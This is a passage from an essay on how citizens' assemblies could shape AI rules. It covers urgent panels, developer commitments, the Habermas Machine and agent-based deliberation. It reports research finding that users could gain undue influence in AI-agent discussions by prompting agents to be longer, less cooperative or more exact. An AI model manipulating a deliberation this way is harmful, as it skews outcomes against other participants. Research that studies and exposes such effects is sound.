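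Some users would resent any outcome. Participants in the 2025 poll became more open to independent agents if users gave the final approval, but an assistant that contacts a doctor by itself would act without that approval. The developer could show users a one-page statement of the members' reasons on both sides, as Oregon does for voters. It could also let users choose how the assistant responds when only they could be harmed. The man with epilepsy could not be given that choice, because it would also affect other people on the road, who have not agreed to it.

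### An urgent ruling on one case

Suppose an AI agent handles the records of a food company. It finds a lab result showing contamination in a batch of baby food. A manager tells it to delete the result and release the batch that evening. Nothing in the agent's guidelines covers the situation, so it stops and refers the question to the developer, which has a few hours to reply.

No ordinary assembly could meet that deadline, so the developer would need a panel on call. If 12 members were free, the margin of error on an evenly divided question would be 28 percentage points, so even a vote of 8 to 4 would be very weak evidence of what the public thinks. People who are free at an hour's notice also differ from people who are at work or looking after children.

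An urgent panel would have no time to learn to work together or to hear opposing experts. It would rely on a summary from the developer's staff, whose choice of what to include would frame the case. Nobody would speak for the manager, who might have a second test that cleared the batch. Trial juries also decide single cases, but only after both sides have presented their evidence. The developer could carry out the panel's ruling within minutes, which would be the panel's only advantage over most assemblies. But the public might not hear about the ruling for months if the company's records were confidential.

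*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a better division of labour. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents and officials would respond to emergencies, within limits an assembly had set in advance. An assembly would later review whether they had acted properly. In the baby food case, members could have decided beforehand that an agent may refuse to destroy safety records and must pass the matter to a person, and that only a person may contact the authorities. A later panel could examine a sample of the staff's decisions, with time to hear everyone involved. The sample should be random because a company that picked the cases could leave out the embarrassing ones.

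This arrangement fits what assemblies have done well so far, but it has not itself been tried. Setting limits in advance also works only for types of case that somebody has thought of. A rule about safety records would help with the baby food, but staff would still have to decide some cases by themselves.

### What a developer should promise

A developer that wants useful advice from a citizens' assembly should begin with a narrow question, like those put to assemblies on abortion and assisted dying, so that outsiders can check what the developer does with the answer. Members should also record the minority's reasons, as the French convention on assisted dying did.

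Before recruitment starts, the AI developer should publish a commitment to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. The commitment should specify who decides and what counts as acceptance, which Macron's "without filter" promise left open. Acceptance should mean that the developer changes its written guidelines and publishes test results showing that the model has changed. As in France, a duty to reply would not force the developer to adopt the boldest proposals, but it would make it harder to ignore recommendations silently. Meta has moved in this direction by promising to publish how it uses its polls, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned calls to tell past participants what had happened.

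The steering body should be independent of the developer. The developer could pay the whole cost in advance, while outsiders choose the witnesses, write the ballot and have the right to reword the question. They need these powers in writing, because South Australia's advisory board was responsible for fairness but did not control the method. Several developers could commission an assembly together, which would reduce each one's influence but would not remove interests they share, such as wanting people to use AI agents.

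Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want independence from governments as well. They compare the race to build powerful AI to a hunt in which each hunter would rather wait with the others for a stag but grabs a hare for fear that someone else will leave first. They argue that companies and countries might all prefer to slow down if each could trust the rest to do the same. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot give rivals that confidence. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity. Such an assembly might well be more trustworthy than a panel chosen by one company or country, but we cannot tell from the record of national assemblies whether Washington and Beijing would trust it.

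The developer should also bring its draft rule back to the members before adopting it, along with examples of how the model behaves under it. OpenAI's survey lacked this check. Separate panels in several countries, with some variety in their witnesses, would show how much the answer depended on the organisers. Each rule should have a review date, because changes of opinion can fade, as they did after the Dallas experiment, and the facts about AI may change as quickly.

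### Can AI widen the discussion?

Assemblies are small because conversation takes time. Fishkin describes a three-way conflict between mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation. AI might ease this conflict by doing some of a facilitator's work for thousands of groups at once.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the top statements. Members rank these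 and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

The simulated election tends to reward compromise. Suppose five people consider when an assistant may contact a doctor without the user's permission:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | Only to save a life | Whenever serious harm is likely |
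| 1 | Only to save a life | Whenever serious harm is likely | Never |
| 2 | Whenever serious harm is likely | Only to save a life | Never |

"Only to save a life" beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although only one person put it first. The system can use the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks a statement that beats every other one, if such a statement exists. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

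Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements written after the criticisms gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share. The results held in a demographically representative British sample. Each question took about 15 minutes.

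Fifteen minutes of writing to a machine is impressively fast, but it replaces only part of an assembly. Participants did not question witnesses or talk to one another, and discussion seems to cause most of the opinion change in deliberative polls. Tessler and colleagues assume that other people or systems will collect the opinions and manage any live conversation. A statement can also win support by being vague. When Google DeepMind and University of Chicago researchers had AI agents draft rules for groups of other agents, the simulated people they represented were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, so that one could gain only if another lost.

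*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that work. In its main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways to divide a budget for AI safety and rated them out of 10. They gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent to speak for them after an interview, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone.

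The researchers report that sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, but that figure comes from the most favourable of their three measures. The same calculation gives 58% (0.33 ÷ 0.57) on the direct comparison at the end and 40% (0.08 ÷ 0.20) on ratings during the discussions. Nobody in the experiment discussed anything with another human, and participants split evenly when asked how sending an agent would compare with a discussion among people.

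A discussion between agents can also be unfair in new ways. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that people got a budget closer to their own wishes if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence. A person who knew these tricks, or had access to a better model, would have more say. Four in five human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

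A deeper objection is that people who send an agent don't deliberate themselves. An assembly member can hear a nurse or an opponent and change their mind, but an agent mostly represents the opinion its user started with. Participants did revise their budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after sending an agent, and by 15.4 after taking part themselves. But the experiment had no control group that only answered twice, so some of both changes may be ordinary inconsistency. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) sensibly argues that AI should make it easier for people to take part but should not substitute its judgment for theirs.

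Because Landemore thinks time is short, she proposes that AI companies start by using their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions between people would then correct the draft, and national and global assemblies could later replace it. The technical part is plausible, since Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week.

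She concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. This shows that a flawed beginning can be improved, but women had to fight for the correction, in some countries for more than a century. A draft from the companies' own chatbots would also give those companies the first say over a document meant to restrain them. Adding participants would not fix either problem, just as adding seats does not make a skewed assembly representative.

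A more modest use of AI would be to help human members with material they cannot get through, such as the public contributions that the French climate convention hardly used. An AI system could group these by argument and point out arguments that no witness had raised. Members could check the groups against a small random sample of the originals, and they would still do the arguing and voting themselves.
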